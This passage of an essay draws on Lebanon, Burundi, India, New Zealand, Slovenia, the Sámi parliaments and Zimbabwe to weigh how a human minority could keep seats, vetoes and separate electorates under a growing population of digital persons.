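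Suppose humans could veto only laws that reduce their payments, and the legislature passed a law reserving most of the electricity supply for computers. Human energy bills might double. Humans would say the law had effectively cut their payments, and digital persons would say it was an ordinary energy law outside the veto. Disputes like this would be constant under such a narrow veto. A veto over every law would avoid them, but humans could then hold up a routine repair to a data center until they won larger payments, which would give the digital majority a strong reason to abolish the veto.

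## What happens to fixed shares when the population changes?

Lebanon has divided its parliament between Christians and Muslims by a fixed ratio since 1943. It kept the ratio for decades while the population changed, and it has not held a census since 1932. Burundi's constitution gives Tutsi 40% of the seats in the National Assembly, although they are only about 14% of the population. Burundi has kept this quota but lowered the number of votes needed to pass a law.

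### Lebanon's only census

France created Lebanon's present borders in 1920 by adding large areas to Mount Lebanon, a mostly Christian district. According to The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects*, Christians had made up 79% of Mount Lebanon's population in 1860. Many people in the added areas were Sunni or Shia Muslims.

A census held by the French authorities in 1932 registered about 1.05 million Lebanese, nearly a quarter of whom lived abroad. With emigrants included, 59% of Lebanese were Christian and 40% were Muslim. But about 85% of the emigrants were Christian, and among residents of Lebanon the two groups were almost equal. Published totals for the census differ. Country Studies gives 861,399, including people abroad, while An-Nahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) gives 875,252.

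There was also a dispute over who counted as Lebanese. The authorities accepted thousands of Armenian refugees, who were Christians, but left out many Bedouin and Kurds, who were Muslims. The political scientist Rania Maktabi, quoted in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*, argues that the country's Muslim majority "did not primarily evolve over time". If she is right, the main problem with the census was that it was wrong from the start, rather than that it became outdated.

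These arguments soon affected seats in parliament. Before the 1943 election, the temporary head of state, Ayyub Thabit, allotted 32 seats to Christians and 22 to Muslims, which matched the count that included emigrants. Muslim leaders threatened a boycott, and British and French officials helped broker a compromise of 30 seats to 25. This ratio of six to five was a bargain between the two counts, although many accounts trace it directly to the census. The Monthly's figures for residents would have given the two sides almost equal numbers of seats, and its full figures, which included emigrants, would have given Christians about three seats for every two Muslim ones.

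Later in 1943 the president, Bishara al-Khuri, and the prime minister, Riad al-Solh, made an unwritten agreement known as the National Pact. The president would be a Maronite, from the largest Christian church, and the prime minister would be a Sunni. Christians would give up French protection, and Muslims would give up the idea of joining Syria. The speaker of parliament is a Shia, by a custom that developed soon afterwards. From 1943 until 1992, every parliament had a number of seats divisible by 11, so that they could be divided exactly in the ratio.

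No government has held another census. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (2009) attributes this to fear that the results would strain the political formula. Christians, and especially Maronites, had the most to lose from a new count. Estimates give a rough idea of how the population changed:

| Year | Christian share of Lebanese | Christian share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 59% with emigrants, about 50% without | 55% from 1943 |
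| Mid-1950s | About 54%, by official estimate | 55% |
| 1975 | No count, but probably less than half | 55% |
| 2006 | 35% | 50% |
| 2016 | 33.5%, by projection | 50% |
| 2019 | About 31% | 50% |

The last figure follows from An-Nahar's report that the number of Christians had risen by about 175% since 1932, and the number of Muslims by 785%. Christians made up a somewhat larger share of the electoral roll, about 40% in 2009, because it lists only people aged 21 and over, and Christians are older on average. None of these figures describes residents reliably, because Lebanon's civil registry includes many people who live abroad and, as *The Population of Lebanon* explains, records people by their family's place of origin.

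Birth rates account for much of the change, but the state can also change the totals by granting citizenship. A Lebanese decree of June 1994 naturalized about 153,000 people, and marriages and births had raised the number to more than 202,000 by the time The Monthly published its figures. Almost four-fifths of them were Muslim. A government that could register new digital citizens could do the same on a far larger scale.

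### Did the ratio cause the civil war?

By 1975 Muslims were probably the majority in Lebanon, but they held only 45 of the 99 seats in parliament. Maronite Christians held the presidency and the command of the army. Civil war began that April. In August an alliance of left-wing and mostly Muslim parties, led by the Druze politician Kamal Jumblatt, demanded an end to representation by religion. The war lasted until 1990 and killed about 150,000 people.

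The timing suggests that the ratio was not the main cause of the war. It had been in force for 32 years when the war began, whereas Palestinian armed groups had become powerful in Lebanon only recently. A 1969 agreement let them fight Israel from Lebanese territory, and many more fighters arrived after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. Israel retaliated with raids on Lebanon. The war began on 13 April 1975, when Christian militiamen attacked a bus in Beirut and killed more than 20 Palestinians, hours after gunmen killed several people outside a church.

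Poverty also mattered. Many Shia had left the south to escape the raids or look for work, and had settled in poor suburbs around a wealthy capital. They had reason to resent Sunni and Shia landowners as well as the Maronite leadership, and changing the ratio of Christian to Muslim seats would have done little to reduce their poverty.

The clearest evidence that Lebanon's civil war was about more than seat shares is that it went on for another 14 years after President Suleiman Frangieh announced a Syrian-backed plan in February 1976 to divide parliamentary seats equally between Christians and Muslims. Syria sent in troops in 1976, and Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982. By the end, Christian forces were fighting one another, and so were Shia forces.

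Still, the ratio probably made the state easier to break. Many Muslims sympathized with the Palestinians and did not want an army under Maronite command to fight them, and in 1976 the army split. A fairer division of power might have given more Muslims a reason to defend the state, though it would not have kept Syria, Israel or the Palestinian groups out of Lebanon.

### What changed at Taif

In October 1989 the surviving members of parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, to negotiate an end to the war. Voters had elected them in 1972, and they had extended their own terms ever since. They agreed to give Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, which a 1992 law set at 64 each.

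Taif also moved most of the Maronite president's powers to the cabinet, which has equal numbers of Christian and Muslim ministers. If the cabinet cannot reach consensus, it now needs a two-thirds majority to decide listed major subjects, including the budget, war and the electoral law.

Equal seats still gave Christians more weight than their share of the population. On The Monthly's projection for 2016, each Christian had about twice as much representation as each Muslim. But the justification had changed. According to an essay in Jadaliyya, Taif ended the Maronites' claim that being the largest community entitled them to the most representation. It kept the idea of Lebanon as a country where every community belongs, whatever its size. Lebanese politicians still repeat an assurance attributed to Rafik Hariri, the Sunni prime minister for much of the 1990s, that Muslims had stopped counting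 how many people each community had.

Reserving half the seats for Christians does not always give Christian voters half the influence. Everyone in a district can vote for both its Christian and Muslim candidates, so in a mostly Muslim district, Muslim voters may decide which Christian wins.

The Taif Agreement included a promise to end representation by religion altogether. Under the amended constitution, the first parliament with equal numbers of Christians and Muslims was supposed to set up a national committee to plan the change. Once voters had elected a parliament without religious quotas, a new senate would represent the religious communities on major national questions. The plan had no deadline, and more than three decades later Lebanon still has its quotas and has no senate. Citizens outside the recognized sects still have no seats of their own.

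### A third of the cabinet

The next major change, again made without a population count, followed fighting in May 2008. When the government tried to shut down the private telephone network of Hezbollah, the Shia party and militia, Hezbollah and its allies seized much of west Beirut. An agreement reached in Doha, Qatar, then gave the Hezbollah-led opposition 11 of the 30 cabinet posts.

In a cabinet of 30, it takes eleven ministers to block a two-thirds majority. Eleven is also more than a third of the cabinet, so the government falls if they all resign. The Doha arrangement applied to one cabinet, but parties kept bargaining for the same share. In the next cabinet the opposition had only ten ministers. In January 2011 they persuaded an eleventh, whom the president had chosen, to resign with them, and the government fell.

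Parliament has also left the presidency vacant several times. By custom, 86 of the 128 members must attend for a vote on a new president, so 43 can block the vote by staying away. Lebanon had no president for six months in 2007–08, for 29 months in 2014–16, and from October 2022 until members elected Joseph Aoun on 9 January 2025. Christians had kept their exclusive right to the presidency, but could not fill it without the agreement of Muslim members.

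Lebanon's parliamentary elections were due in May 2026. On 9 March, during a new war between Israel and Hezbollah, members voted to extend their own terms by two years. The vote was 76 to 41, with four abstentions, according to Yeniçağ's *Lübnan'da seçimlere savaş engeli*. Outlook India's *Lebanon Extends Parliament Term by Two Years* reports that a bloc led by the Christian politician Samir Geagea had proposed a delay of only six months. By October some people were discussing an extension to 2030, but Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or political agreement behind the idea.

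Humans should not base a fixed share on their numbers, because the share would become harder to defend each time a new count showed that they were a smaller part of the population. Lebanon responded to this problem by no longer taking a census, but that would hardly work with digital minds, because whoever powers and pays for their computers could estimate how many there are.

### Burundi's quota and its two-thirds rule

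Burundi's shares were openly out of proportion to its population from the start. About 85% of Burundians are Hutu, but Tutsi politicians and officers had dominated the country for most of the years since independence in 1962. In 1993 voters elected the first Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye. Tutsi officers murdered him that October, and about 300,000 people died in the civil war that followed.

Negotiators at Arusha, in Tanzania, had to satisfy two groups with good reason to fear each other. Hutu parties wanted majority rule and an army that would not overthrow the winner of an election, while Tutsi parties wanted a guarantee that an elected majority would not exclude or attack them. Raffoul and Ndayiragije, in *The review of constitutionalized ethnic quotas in Burundi*, summarize the bargain as "security for the minority and democracy for the majority".

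The peace agreement of 2000 and the constitution of 2005 gave Tutsi 40% of the seats in the National Assembly and cabinet, and half of those in the Senate, army and police. Each house also had three members from the Twa, a much smaller group.

The quota in the Assembly gave Tutsi a veto because laws needed a two-thirds majority. In a chamber with 60 Hutu and 40 Tutsi members, Tutsi could block a law even if six of them voted with the Hutu members.

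The weak point was how Tutsi won their seats. At Arusha the Tutsi parties asked for separate electorates because they feared that a common one would choose Tutsi whom most Tutsi did not trust. The Hutu parties and the mediators refused because they thought separate electorates would deepen the division, and they wanted to encourage parties that included both groups. Under the rules adopted instead, everyone votes for party lists, and no more than two of any three consecutive candidates on a list may come from the same group. If the results still fall short of the quota, the electoral commission appoints extra members.

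This worked well in one respect. Vandeginste and Raffoul (2023) found that Burundi had experienced no large-scale violence between Hutu and Tutsi since 2005. Parties that had grown out of Hutu rebel groups recruited Tutsi candidates, and appeals to ethnicity largely disappeared from election campaigns.

But the fear about unrepresentative members also proved justified. The ruling CNDD-FDD began as a Hutu rebel group. It helped to split UPRONA, formerly the main Tutsi party, and filled much of the quota with its own Tutsi members. After the 2020 election, 39 of its 86 members in the Assembly were Tutsi. After a court ruling in 2008 and a new electoral code in 2009, members could lose their seats for defying their party. Raffoul and Ndayiragije note that the Assembly did not divide along ethnic lines even over a truth commission or the return of land. Ethnicity may have become less important,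 but Tutsi members also had little freedom to vote against their party.

### How Burundi kept the quota and dropped the veto

In 2014 Burundi's government tried to amend the constitution through the Assembly and fell one vote short. In 2018 President Pierre Nkurunziza put a new constitution to a referendum instead. It passed with 73% of the vote, in what rights groups called a climate of fear and intimidation, according to TRT World's *Burundi approves new constitution extending presidential term limit*.

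The new constitution let the Assembly pass ordinary laws by a simple majority. Tutsi kept their 40% of the seats, but in a chamber of 100 they would now need at least ten Hutu votes to block a law. The constitution also ended the requirement for a government of national unity and left only a ceremonial role for the vice-president, who must come from a different ethnic group and party than the president.

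Some other changes to the quotas also favored the Hutu leadership. The 2018 constitution extended the quotas to the courts, where Tutsi had long been overrepresented, and abolished them for the intelligence service, which the opposition feared. In the courts, the quota could limit how many posts Tutsi held. A guaranteed share for humans could likewise become a limit in any profession that humans still dominated.

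Power had meanwhile moved to places without quotas. Vandeginste and Raffoul describe a ruling party led by an informal "club of the generals", all of them Hutu former fighters, with a youth wing that operates partly as a militia. Hutu loyalists received the most influential ministries. In its 2023 report *Trois ans au pouvoir gestion des quotas ethnique et gestion du pouvoir*, the Burundian human rights group Ligue Iteka counted 26 people at the presidency, 24 of them Hutu and two Tutsi.

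Burundi's 2025 elections kept the quotas but removed almost every other limit on the government. According to Nzopfabarushe and Ntakirutimana (2026), in *La consolidation de l’autoritarisme à l’épreuve de la fragilité macroéconomique persistante*, the electoral commission accepted only two parties' lists without reservations, and the CNDD-FDD won every elective seat in the Assembly. It also took all 13 Senate seats, which went to one Hutu and one Tutsi from each of five provinces and to three Twa, according to International IDEA's *Ruling party CNDD-FDD secures all seats in Senate election* (2025). Tutsi therefore still had half of the ten provincial seats, but every senator belonged to the same party.

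The lesson from Burundi is that humans should entrench the voting threshold in the same clause as their share of seats.

### The review of the quotas

The 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to review the ethnic quotas and decide whether to end or extend them. The review began on 31 July 2023 with public meetings around the country, and the Senate was to report to the president. Vandeginste and Raffoul were surprised that the Senate did not also commission a study of what the quotas had achieved.

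Opinions at the meetings varied. Le Renouveau, a Burundian newspaper, reported that most of the ministry officials at one of them opposed abolition. In DW's *Burundi : quid des quotas ethniques ?* (2023), UPRONA's president said the quotas had helped hold the country together, while the leader of another party wanted appointments based only on competence.

Burundians also disagreed about what the quotas were for. Some saw them as a remedy for the past exclusion of Hutu, and thought the country could drop them once enough Hutu had jobs in the state. Others saw them as protection for the Tutsi, who would need it for as long as they had reason to be afraid. Both views supported the same rules in 2005, but they imply different dates for ending the quotas.

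The reviewers were not neutral either. When the review began, 34 of the 36 elected senators belonged to the ruling party, and its Tutsi members risked losing their seats if they opposed the party. Yet the quotas still applied in the elections of June and July 2025, perhaps partly because they no longer threatened the government.

### Frozen, indexed or temporary?

A constitution can name a group and freeze its share, as Lebanon and Burundi did. It can tie the share to the group's size, as New Zealand does with its Māori seats. Or it can let the share expire on a fixed date.

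A fast-growing digital population would put each of these arrangements under much more strain than any human population has. Suppose humans and digital persons start out equal in number, and the digital population doubles every three months. Humans would go from half of the population to a third in the first three months. Lebanon's Christians took about eighty years to go from half of the residents to a third of the registered citizens.

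The table compares an indexed share with a frozen share of 34 seats in a 100-seat chamber. The last column gives the ratio of seats per human to seats per digital person under the frozen share.

| Time | Digital persons per human | Human seats if indexed | Relative weight of a human if frozen at 34 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 2 | 33 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4 | 20 | 2 |
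| 1 year | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| 21 months | 128 | 1 | 66 |
| 30 months | 1,024 | 0 | 528 |

If laws needed 67 votes, an indexed share would leave humans one seat short of a veto after three months. Less frequent counts would only delay the loss and make it more sudden. With annual counts, humans would drop from 50 seats to six after the first year. Indexing also gives everyone a reason to manipulate the count, as in the arguments over Lebanon's emigrants, and digital persons could add to their numbers much faster than emigrants could register.

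A minimum would prevent the human share from falling to zero. But if the minimum were high enough to matter, the human share would fall to it within months and then stay fixed there.

A share that expires is easier for the majority to accept, which is one reason the text of power-sharing agreements often describes them as temporary. But the expiry date doesn't depend on how safe humans will be when it arrives. After only two years, there would be 256 digital persons for every human. Humans would have to ask for an extension just when they had the least to offer in return.

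What happens if nobody acts also matters. The Taif Agreement promised to end religious quotas but set no deadline, and Lebanon still has them. Burundi set a period for reviewing its quotas, but the clause does not specify what happens to them if the Senate fails to decide. A human share meant to be temporary could end when a condition was met, for instance when humans no longer depended on public payments. The constitution would then have to name somebody both sides trusted to judge whether that had happened.

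Of the three, only a frozen share would still protect humans after the digital population had doubled ten times. It would work best if the constitution froze only the human part. Digital persons would include different groups, such as emulations and artificial intelligences, and some would grow much faster than others. If each group had fixed seats, the slow-growing ones would soon be heavily overrepresented, and groups that appeared later might have none. The Taif Agreement was meant to avoid this by fixing each side's half of the seats and dividing each half among the sects in proportion to their size, but without a census the sects' seats stayed fixed too. Regular counts could keep the division of digital seats up to date without affecting the human ones.

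Freezing the human share would not prevent conflict by itself. With a fixed share, a human would have eight times the weight of a digital person after one year and more than 500 times after two and a half years. The digital majority's reasons for abolishing the arrangement, and its power to do so, would grow just as quickly.

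## How much influence do reserved seats give a very small minority?

A reserved seat guarantees a group a member in the legislature, but voters from other groups may decide who that member is, as in Lebanon and Burundi. In 1932, Indian politicians fought over whether only a group's own voters should elect its members. The same choice would determine whether members holding seats reserved for humans answered to humans.

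### Who elects the reserved member?

B. R. Ambedkar led many of India's Dalits, the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable. He wanted separate electorates, in which only Dalits would vote for Dalit representatives. Dalits were a minority almost everywhere, so he expected representatives who needed other Hindus' votes to answer to those voters rather than to Dalits.

In August 1932 the British government granted Dalits separate electorates and also let them vote for general candidates. Mohandas Gandhi, then in a British jail near Poona, believed that this would divide Hindus and make untouchability permanent. On 20 September he began a fast, saying he would continue until he died unless the British withdrew the plan.

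Ambedkar gave way after four days. If Gandhi had died, many Hindus would have blamed Ambedkar and might have attacked Dalits across the country. Their agreement, the Poona Pact, roughly doubled the number of Dalit seats in the provincial legislatures, to 148, but let the general electorate fill them. Dalits voted separately only in a primary, which chose four candidates for each seat.

The primary gave Dalits less control than it seems to. Each voter had one vote, so a candidate with just over a fifth of the votes was sure to be among the four. Other Hindus could then elect that candidate even if nearly 80% of Dalits had voted for someone else. In *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), Ambedkar argued that the extra seats did not make up for losing the second vote, which would have given other Hindu politicians a reason to seek Dalit support.

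India's 1950 constitution kept the joint electorate and dropped the primary. Ambedkar, who had chaired the committee that drafted it, ran for a reserved seat in Bombay in the first general election and lost to a Congress party candidate. Today 84 of the 543 elected seats in the lower house are reserved for Scheduled Castes, the official term for Dalits. Another 47 are reserved for Scheduled Tribes, a category of indigenous communities. Dalits are a minority of the voters in nearly all the constituencies reserved for them.

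If digital persons outnumbered humans by a thousand to one, a joint electorate would let them choose every human member. A primary like the one in the Poona Pact would not help much, because the digital majority would need only one agreeable human among the four candidates that humans nominated.

### What India's reserved seats achieved

Even members who depend on other groups' votes may do something for their own group. Researchers have had unusually good opportunities to test this in India, where the number of seats reserved for a group in a state's assembly depends on the group's share of the population at the last census and is adjusted only after a delay. Two states with the same share of Dalits today can therefore have different shares of Dalit legislators, because one state's quota still reflects an older count.

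In *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*, Rohini Pande (2003) used these delays to study 16 states from 1960 to 1992. An extra percentage point of seats for Scheduled Castes increased the share of government jobs set aside for minorities by about 0.6 points. An extra point for Scheduled Tribes increased the share of state spending on tribal welfare programs by about 0.8 points.

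Aimee Chin and Nishith Prakash (2011) used a similar method in *The Redistributive Effects of Political Reservation for Minorities*, which covers 16 states from 1960 to 2000. They found that more seats for Scheduled Tribes reduced poverty, especially in the countryside, but that more seats for Scheduled Castes had no effect on it.

The two results for Scheduled Castes are compatible, because a job quota mostly helps people with enough education to qualify for a government job. It can grow without making much difference to the poor. Geography probably explains some of the contrast with Scheduled Tribes, who are more concentrated in particular areas and often make up a large share of the voters in their reserved constituencies. Legislators in those seats therefore have more reason to answer to Scheduled Tribe voters, even under a joint electorate.

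Francesca Jensenius (2015) looked for local effects in *Development from Representation?* She compared more than 3,100 assembly constituencies in 15 states in 1971 and 2001, matching those reserved for Scheduled Castes with similar unreserved ones. She detected no effect after three decades on overall development or on the gap between Scheduled Castes and everyone else.

Her result suggests that having a Dalit representative brings Dalits little extra help locally. This is consistent with Pande's result. If Dalit legislators persuade a state to reserve more jobs for Dalits, Dalits in unreserved constituencies can apply too, so a comparison between constituencies would not show the benefit. In *Social Justice through Inclusion* (2017), Jensenius argues that the seats helped in a different way, by producing a generation of experienced Dalit politicians and making it more normal for other Indians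 to deal with Dalits in positions of power.

Village councils, where the presidency rotates among groups, offer another test. To reserve presidencies for a group, officials rank councils by a measure of the group's local numbers, start at the top of the list, and move down it at later elections. Thad Dunning and Janhavi Nilekani compared councils just above and just below the cutoff in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization* (2013). Reserving the presidency had only weak effects on how many jobs and benefits went to Scheduled Castes and Tribes. They found signs that party mattered more. Presidents belong to parties that include several castes, and may reward their party's supporters rather than members of their own caste.

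These studies suggest that reserved seats under a joint electorate can bring a group earmarked programs, but much less reliably change how its members live. Dalits also hold about 15% of the seats in India's lower house, far more than a tiny human minority would get if seats were proportional to population.

### New Zealand's separate electorate

India restricts who can hold a reserved seat. In New Zealand, only voters on the Māori roll can vote in a Māori electorate, but since 1967 candidates there have not had to be Māori.

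Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Maori Electoral Option Report* (1994) puts the Māori population at about 50,000 and the European population, which had 72 seats, at about 250,000. In proportion to their numbers, Māori would have had 12 or 13 of the 76 seats.

The number of Māori seats stayed at four until 1996. Paul Christoffel's *Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament* (2018) shows that this gave Māori roughly their proportional share for nearly 50 years of that time. In 1887 Parliament voted to abolish 21 European seats to save money. The premier had wanted to abolish a Māori seat too, but backed down when the Māori members objected. For many years afterwards the European population grew faster than the Māori one. Māori were clearly underrepresented again from 1943, when their population was growing quickly.

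New Zealand's four Māori members could seldom stop a law. The Waitangi Tribunal describes the early members as "easily outvoted" when they opposed laws that harmed Māori, although they sometimes had considerable influence on the Māori affairs committee. Several of their successors in the early twentieth century became cabinet ministers.

The Labour Party later depended on the four seats for its majority. It won 42 of the 80 seats in the 1946 election, including all four Māori seats, according to The Tally Room's *Political history*. Without those four, Labour would have been level with the National Party at 38 seats each. Labour depended on the Māori seats again from 1957 to 1960.

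The Banzhaf index would overstate the four members' power because they were loyal to Labour. Labour held every Māori seat for half a century, as Taonui notes in *Ngā māngai*. It did not try to abolish the seats, but it had little need to compete for Māori votes, and National had little hope of winning them.

In 1986 a royal commission argued for abolishing New Zealand's Māori seats, largely because two of its aims conflicted. *What the Royal Commission really said about the Maori seats* (No Right Turn, 2007) explains that the commission wanted Māori members to answer to Māori voters, but also wanted every party to compete for Māori votes. Separate seats achieved the first aim at the expense of the second.

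The commission recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP), under which each person votes for a local member and for a party, and the party votes largely determine how many seats each party gets. It expected all parties to seek Māori voters' party votes, so it proposed abolishing the Māori seats. It also proposed exempting parties that mainly represented Māori from the requirement to win 4% of the vote to get a share of seats.

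Most Māori wanted to keep the seats, according to *Royal commission on the electoral system 1986* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. Parliament adopted MMP, kept the seats and dropped the proposed exemption for Māori parties. Since then, the number of Māori seats has depended on how many Māori choose the Māori roll over the general one. It rose to five in 1996 and seven in 2002. Māori voters also cast a party vote that counts the same as everyone else's, so having their own electorates no longer excludes them from the main contest.

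Letting members of a minority choose their electoral roll allows them to decide for themselves whether a separate electorate is worth having. Humans could copy that choice, but not the formula for allocating seats, because it would leave a very small minority without a seat.

### When the Māori seats changed who governed

New Zealand First won all five Māori seats in 1996, in the first MMP election, and held the balance of power. It entered a coalition with National, but according to Te Ara, the party split two years later and three of its five Māori electorate members formed a new party. Labour won the Māori seats back in 1999.

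The next opportunity came after a Labour government passed the 2004 Foreshore and Seabed Act, which stopped Māori from seeking ownership of the coast in court. Tariana Turia resigned from the government in protest, and the Māori Party formed around her. It won four of the seven Māori seats in 2005 and five in 2008, according to Te Ara's *Early party politics*.

In 2008 the Māori Party agreed to support a National government. Under the *National Maori Party agreement*, National dropped its policy of abolishing the Māori seats and promised not to remove them without the consent of Māori, and the Māori Party stopped pressing for entrenchment. The Māori Party also received ministerial posts and a review of the 2004 act, which Parliament replaced in 2011. National did not need the Māori Party's votes to govern, because it could have relied on two other small parties, but having them made it less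 dependent on ACT, a smaller party to its right. When ACT proposed a question on the Māori seats for the 2011 referendum on MMP, the agreement kept it off the ballot, according to the Otago Daily Times' *MMP referendum*.

Māori voters could punish the Māori Party for what it did in government. In 2017, after nine years of supporting National, it lost all its seats. Members chosen by the majority would have had much less reason to worry about what Māori thought.

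The election of 7 November 2026 showed that a few members can affect who governs without joining a government. Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party) asked supporters to vote for its local candidates but give their party votes to Labour or the Greens. It won five Māori electorates. Its party vote was about 0.6% in the preliminary count, according to RNZ's *Former Te Pāti Māori co-leader Te Ururoa Flavell slams ACT’s Māori seats* (2026), and entitled it to only one seat. Under MMP, a party keeps any extra seats it wins locally, and Parliament grows to make room for them.

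The three governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Final election result lands as special votes counted* (2026). Without Te Pāti Māori's four extra seats, Parliament would have had 126 members, and 65 would have been a majority. But National also received extra seats under the same rule. If neither party had received any, the governing parties would have had 59 of 120 seats, still short of a majority.

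Nobody had formed a government by the start of December. Reuters' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong* reports that National was negotiating with Opportunity, a centrist party with seven seats, and that analysts thought the talks could continue into 2027. The Straits Times' *New Zealand centre-left parties urged to assess alternative path to power* reports that a forum of 94 tribal organizations had suggested a coalition of Labour, the Greens, New Zealand First and Te Pāti Māori instead. That coalition would have 70 seats and would need Te Pāti Māori's five for its majority. But before the election Labour and New Zealand First had ruled out working together, and Labour's leader said his party's position had not changed.

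The result also put the seats at risk. New Zealand First wants a binding referendum on them, and ACT's leader, David Seymour, has suggested holding one in November 2027. The Greens and Te Pāti Māori want to entrench the seats, as Te Ao Māori News' *Where the parties stand on Māori policy as post-election talks loom* (2026) explains. New Zealand First voted for a similar entrenchment bill at its first reading in 2019, according to The Spinoff's *The Māori seats explained*.

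Te Pāti Māori also wants an eighth seat. The Māori roll has grown by more than 40,000 since 2023, to 331,576, and includes almost 55% of enrolled Māori voters. But RNZ's *Highest Māori electorate turnout since MMP began* (2026) reports that a bill before Parliament would fix electoral boundaries until the 2032 election. Even an indexed share of seats can therefore fall behind the minority's growth if the majority decides when to update it.

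Seymour blames the Māori seats for the extra members and argues that Māori can vote and win seats without a separate roll (RNZ, *ACT eyes referendum on abolishing Māori seats in coalition talks*, 2026). His second point has some support, since 26% of the new members are of Māori descent, compared with 17% of the population. Willie Jackson, who chairs Labour's Māori caucus, replies that members elected from party lists don't necessarily answer to Māori. Ambedkar made a similar argument about Dalits who needed other Hindus' votes.

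The previous Parliament supports Jackson's view. It began with 34 members of Māori descent, about 28% of the total, according to Te Ao Māori News' *54th Parliament* (2026). Some of them belonged to the governing parties, which abolished the Māori Health Authority in 2024 despite strong opposition from Te Pāti Māori.

### One deputy with a narrow veto

Slovenia protects minorities closer in size to the human minority imagined here. Its 2002 census counted 2,258 Italians (about one person in 870) and 6,243 Hungarians (about one in 315) in a population of almost two million. Each community elects one of the 90 members of the National Assembly.

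Members of the two communities also vote in the ordinary election, so they don't have to choose between a representative of their own and a say in which party governs. Slovenia's Constitutional Court accepted this double vote in 1998 as a justified exception to equal voting. Dalits lost a similar double vote in 1932.

The two deputies can vote on every bill. Article 64 of the constitution limits their veto to laws that exclusively concern their communities, so they could block a change to the special rules for minority-language schools but not a general tax increase. On other subjects they have to bargain. They have usually cooperated with whichever government was in office, which gives them access to ministers even when their votes aren't decisive.

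The veto has survived partly because it constrains the majority so little. A human deputy could use a similar one to stop the legislature from closing human schools or taking away the right to elect human members. But a veto limited to laws that exclusively concern humans would not cover most economic policy, including any budget that paid for both humans and digital persons.

### The Sámi parliaments

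Norway, Sweden and Finland each have a separate parliament for the Sámi, the indigenous people of the far north, but guarantee them no seats in the national parliament. Only registered Sámi can elect the members of the Sámi parliaments. Norway's opened in 1989, Sweden's in 1993 and Finland's, which replaced an earlier elected body, in 1996.

The three Sámi parliaments distribute some public money, especially for language and culture, and advise their national governments on matters that affect the Sámi. Norway has had a formal consultation procedure since 2005. Members of all three parliaments clearly answer to Sámi voters, but none of the parliaments can veto a national law.

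A dispute over wind farms on Norway's Fosen peninsula shows the limits of consultation. The government licensed turbines on land where Sámi herders graze reindeer in winter. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the licenses violated the herders' right to practice their culture. The ruling gave the herders a much stronger bargaining position than consultation had. Even so, the turbines kept running, and the herders reached settlements with the operators in 2023 and 2024.

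The Sámi Parliament has more influence where it appoints some of the people who make the decisions. In Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, it appoints three of the six board members of the organization that owns most of the land. Similarly, an advisory human parliament could tell the government what humans wanted, but to affect what humans received, it would need to appoint members of the boards that allocated land or energy.

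### Which powers should humans ask for first?

If humans could win only a few concessions, the right to elect their own members should come first. A veto would be of little use if digital voters chose the humans who held it.

Separate electorates can hurt a group the size of the Māori population, because politicians running outside those electorates have less reason to seek its votes. A very small human minority would lose much less, since few digital politicians would compete for its votes anyway. Humans could also ask for a second vote in the general election, like the one Slovenia's minorities have, though digital persons might reasonably object to humans voting twice.

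A narrow veto should come next. The digital majority could accept it without giving up much, and it would protect human schools and the human electorate. Human members would still have to bargain over taxes, energy and public payments, and a constitution cannot guarantee that the majority will be divided enough to need their votes. In New Zealand's 2023 election, Te Pāti Māori won six seats, and three other parties formed a government without it. In 2026 it won five, but those three parties were one seat short of a majority.

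## What did the white minorities of Zimbabwe and South Africa secure, and how long did it last?

Māori and the Sámi had to win protection from majorities that already governed them. White Rhodesians and white South Africans negotiated while they still held most of the power, knowing that the settlement would make them a permanent minority. Humans would be in a similar position if they agreed terms with digital persons while still controlling the legislature.

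The white minorities differ morally from a future human minority in an important way. Both had ruled by excluding people because of their race and had used the law to take most of the best land, and they wanted protection partly to keep what they had gained. Humans who had governed themselves before any digital minds existed would have excluded nobody. The difference would shrink if humans first owned digital persons for several decades, grew rich from their unpaid work, and then asked for guarantees.

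### What Lancaster House promised

Rhodesia's white government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule, and then fought a long war against guerrillas. A partial settlement in 1978 led to a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, but reserved 28 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly for whites. Changing the entrenched parts of the new constitution took 78 votes, so the white members could block any change to them. The main guerrilla leaders, Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, went on fighting.

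Britain brought all sides to Lancaster House in London in September 1979. The official report of the talks, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), summarizes the constitution they agreed. Whites, who were about 3% of the population, received 20 of the 100 seats, nearly seven times their share. A separate roll of white, mixed-race and Asian voters elected those members. Their power depended on the subject:

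| Subject | Votes needed out of 100 | Could the 20 members block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laws | A majority of those voting | No |
| Most constitutional amendments | 70 | No, that took 31 |
| Changes to the white seats | 100 for seven years, then 70 | Yes, for seven years |
| Cuts to the bill of rights | 100 for ten years, then 70 | Yes, for ten years |

While the unanimity rules lasted, a single member could block a change to the white seats or a cut to the bill of rights. On everything else, including other constitutional amendments, the 80 other members could outvote the white members.

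The bill of rights protected property owners of every race, though whites owned most of the valuable land. The state could take under-used land to settle farmers on it, but had to pay adequate compensation promptly. Owners could ask the High Court to set the amount, and residents could take the money abroad. Pension rights also counted as property.

Nkomo had asked in his opening statement, "What will be the future of the people's land?" The settlement largely put off the answer. Nkomo and Mugabe accepted the property clause after Britain and the United States promised to help pay for land. When the talks ended, Ian Gilmour, a British minister, told Parliament that Zimbabwe's future depended on "exact compliance" with the agreement (Hansard (1979)). After independence in April 1980, Britain had no practical way to enforce compliance.

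### The seats last seven years

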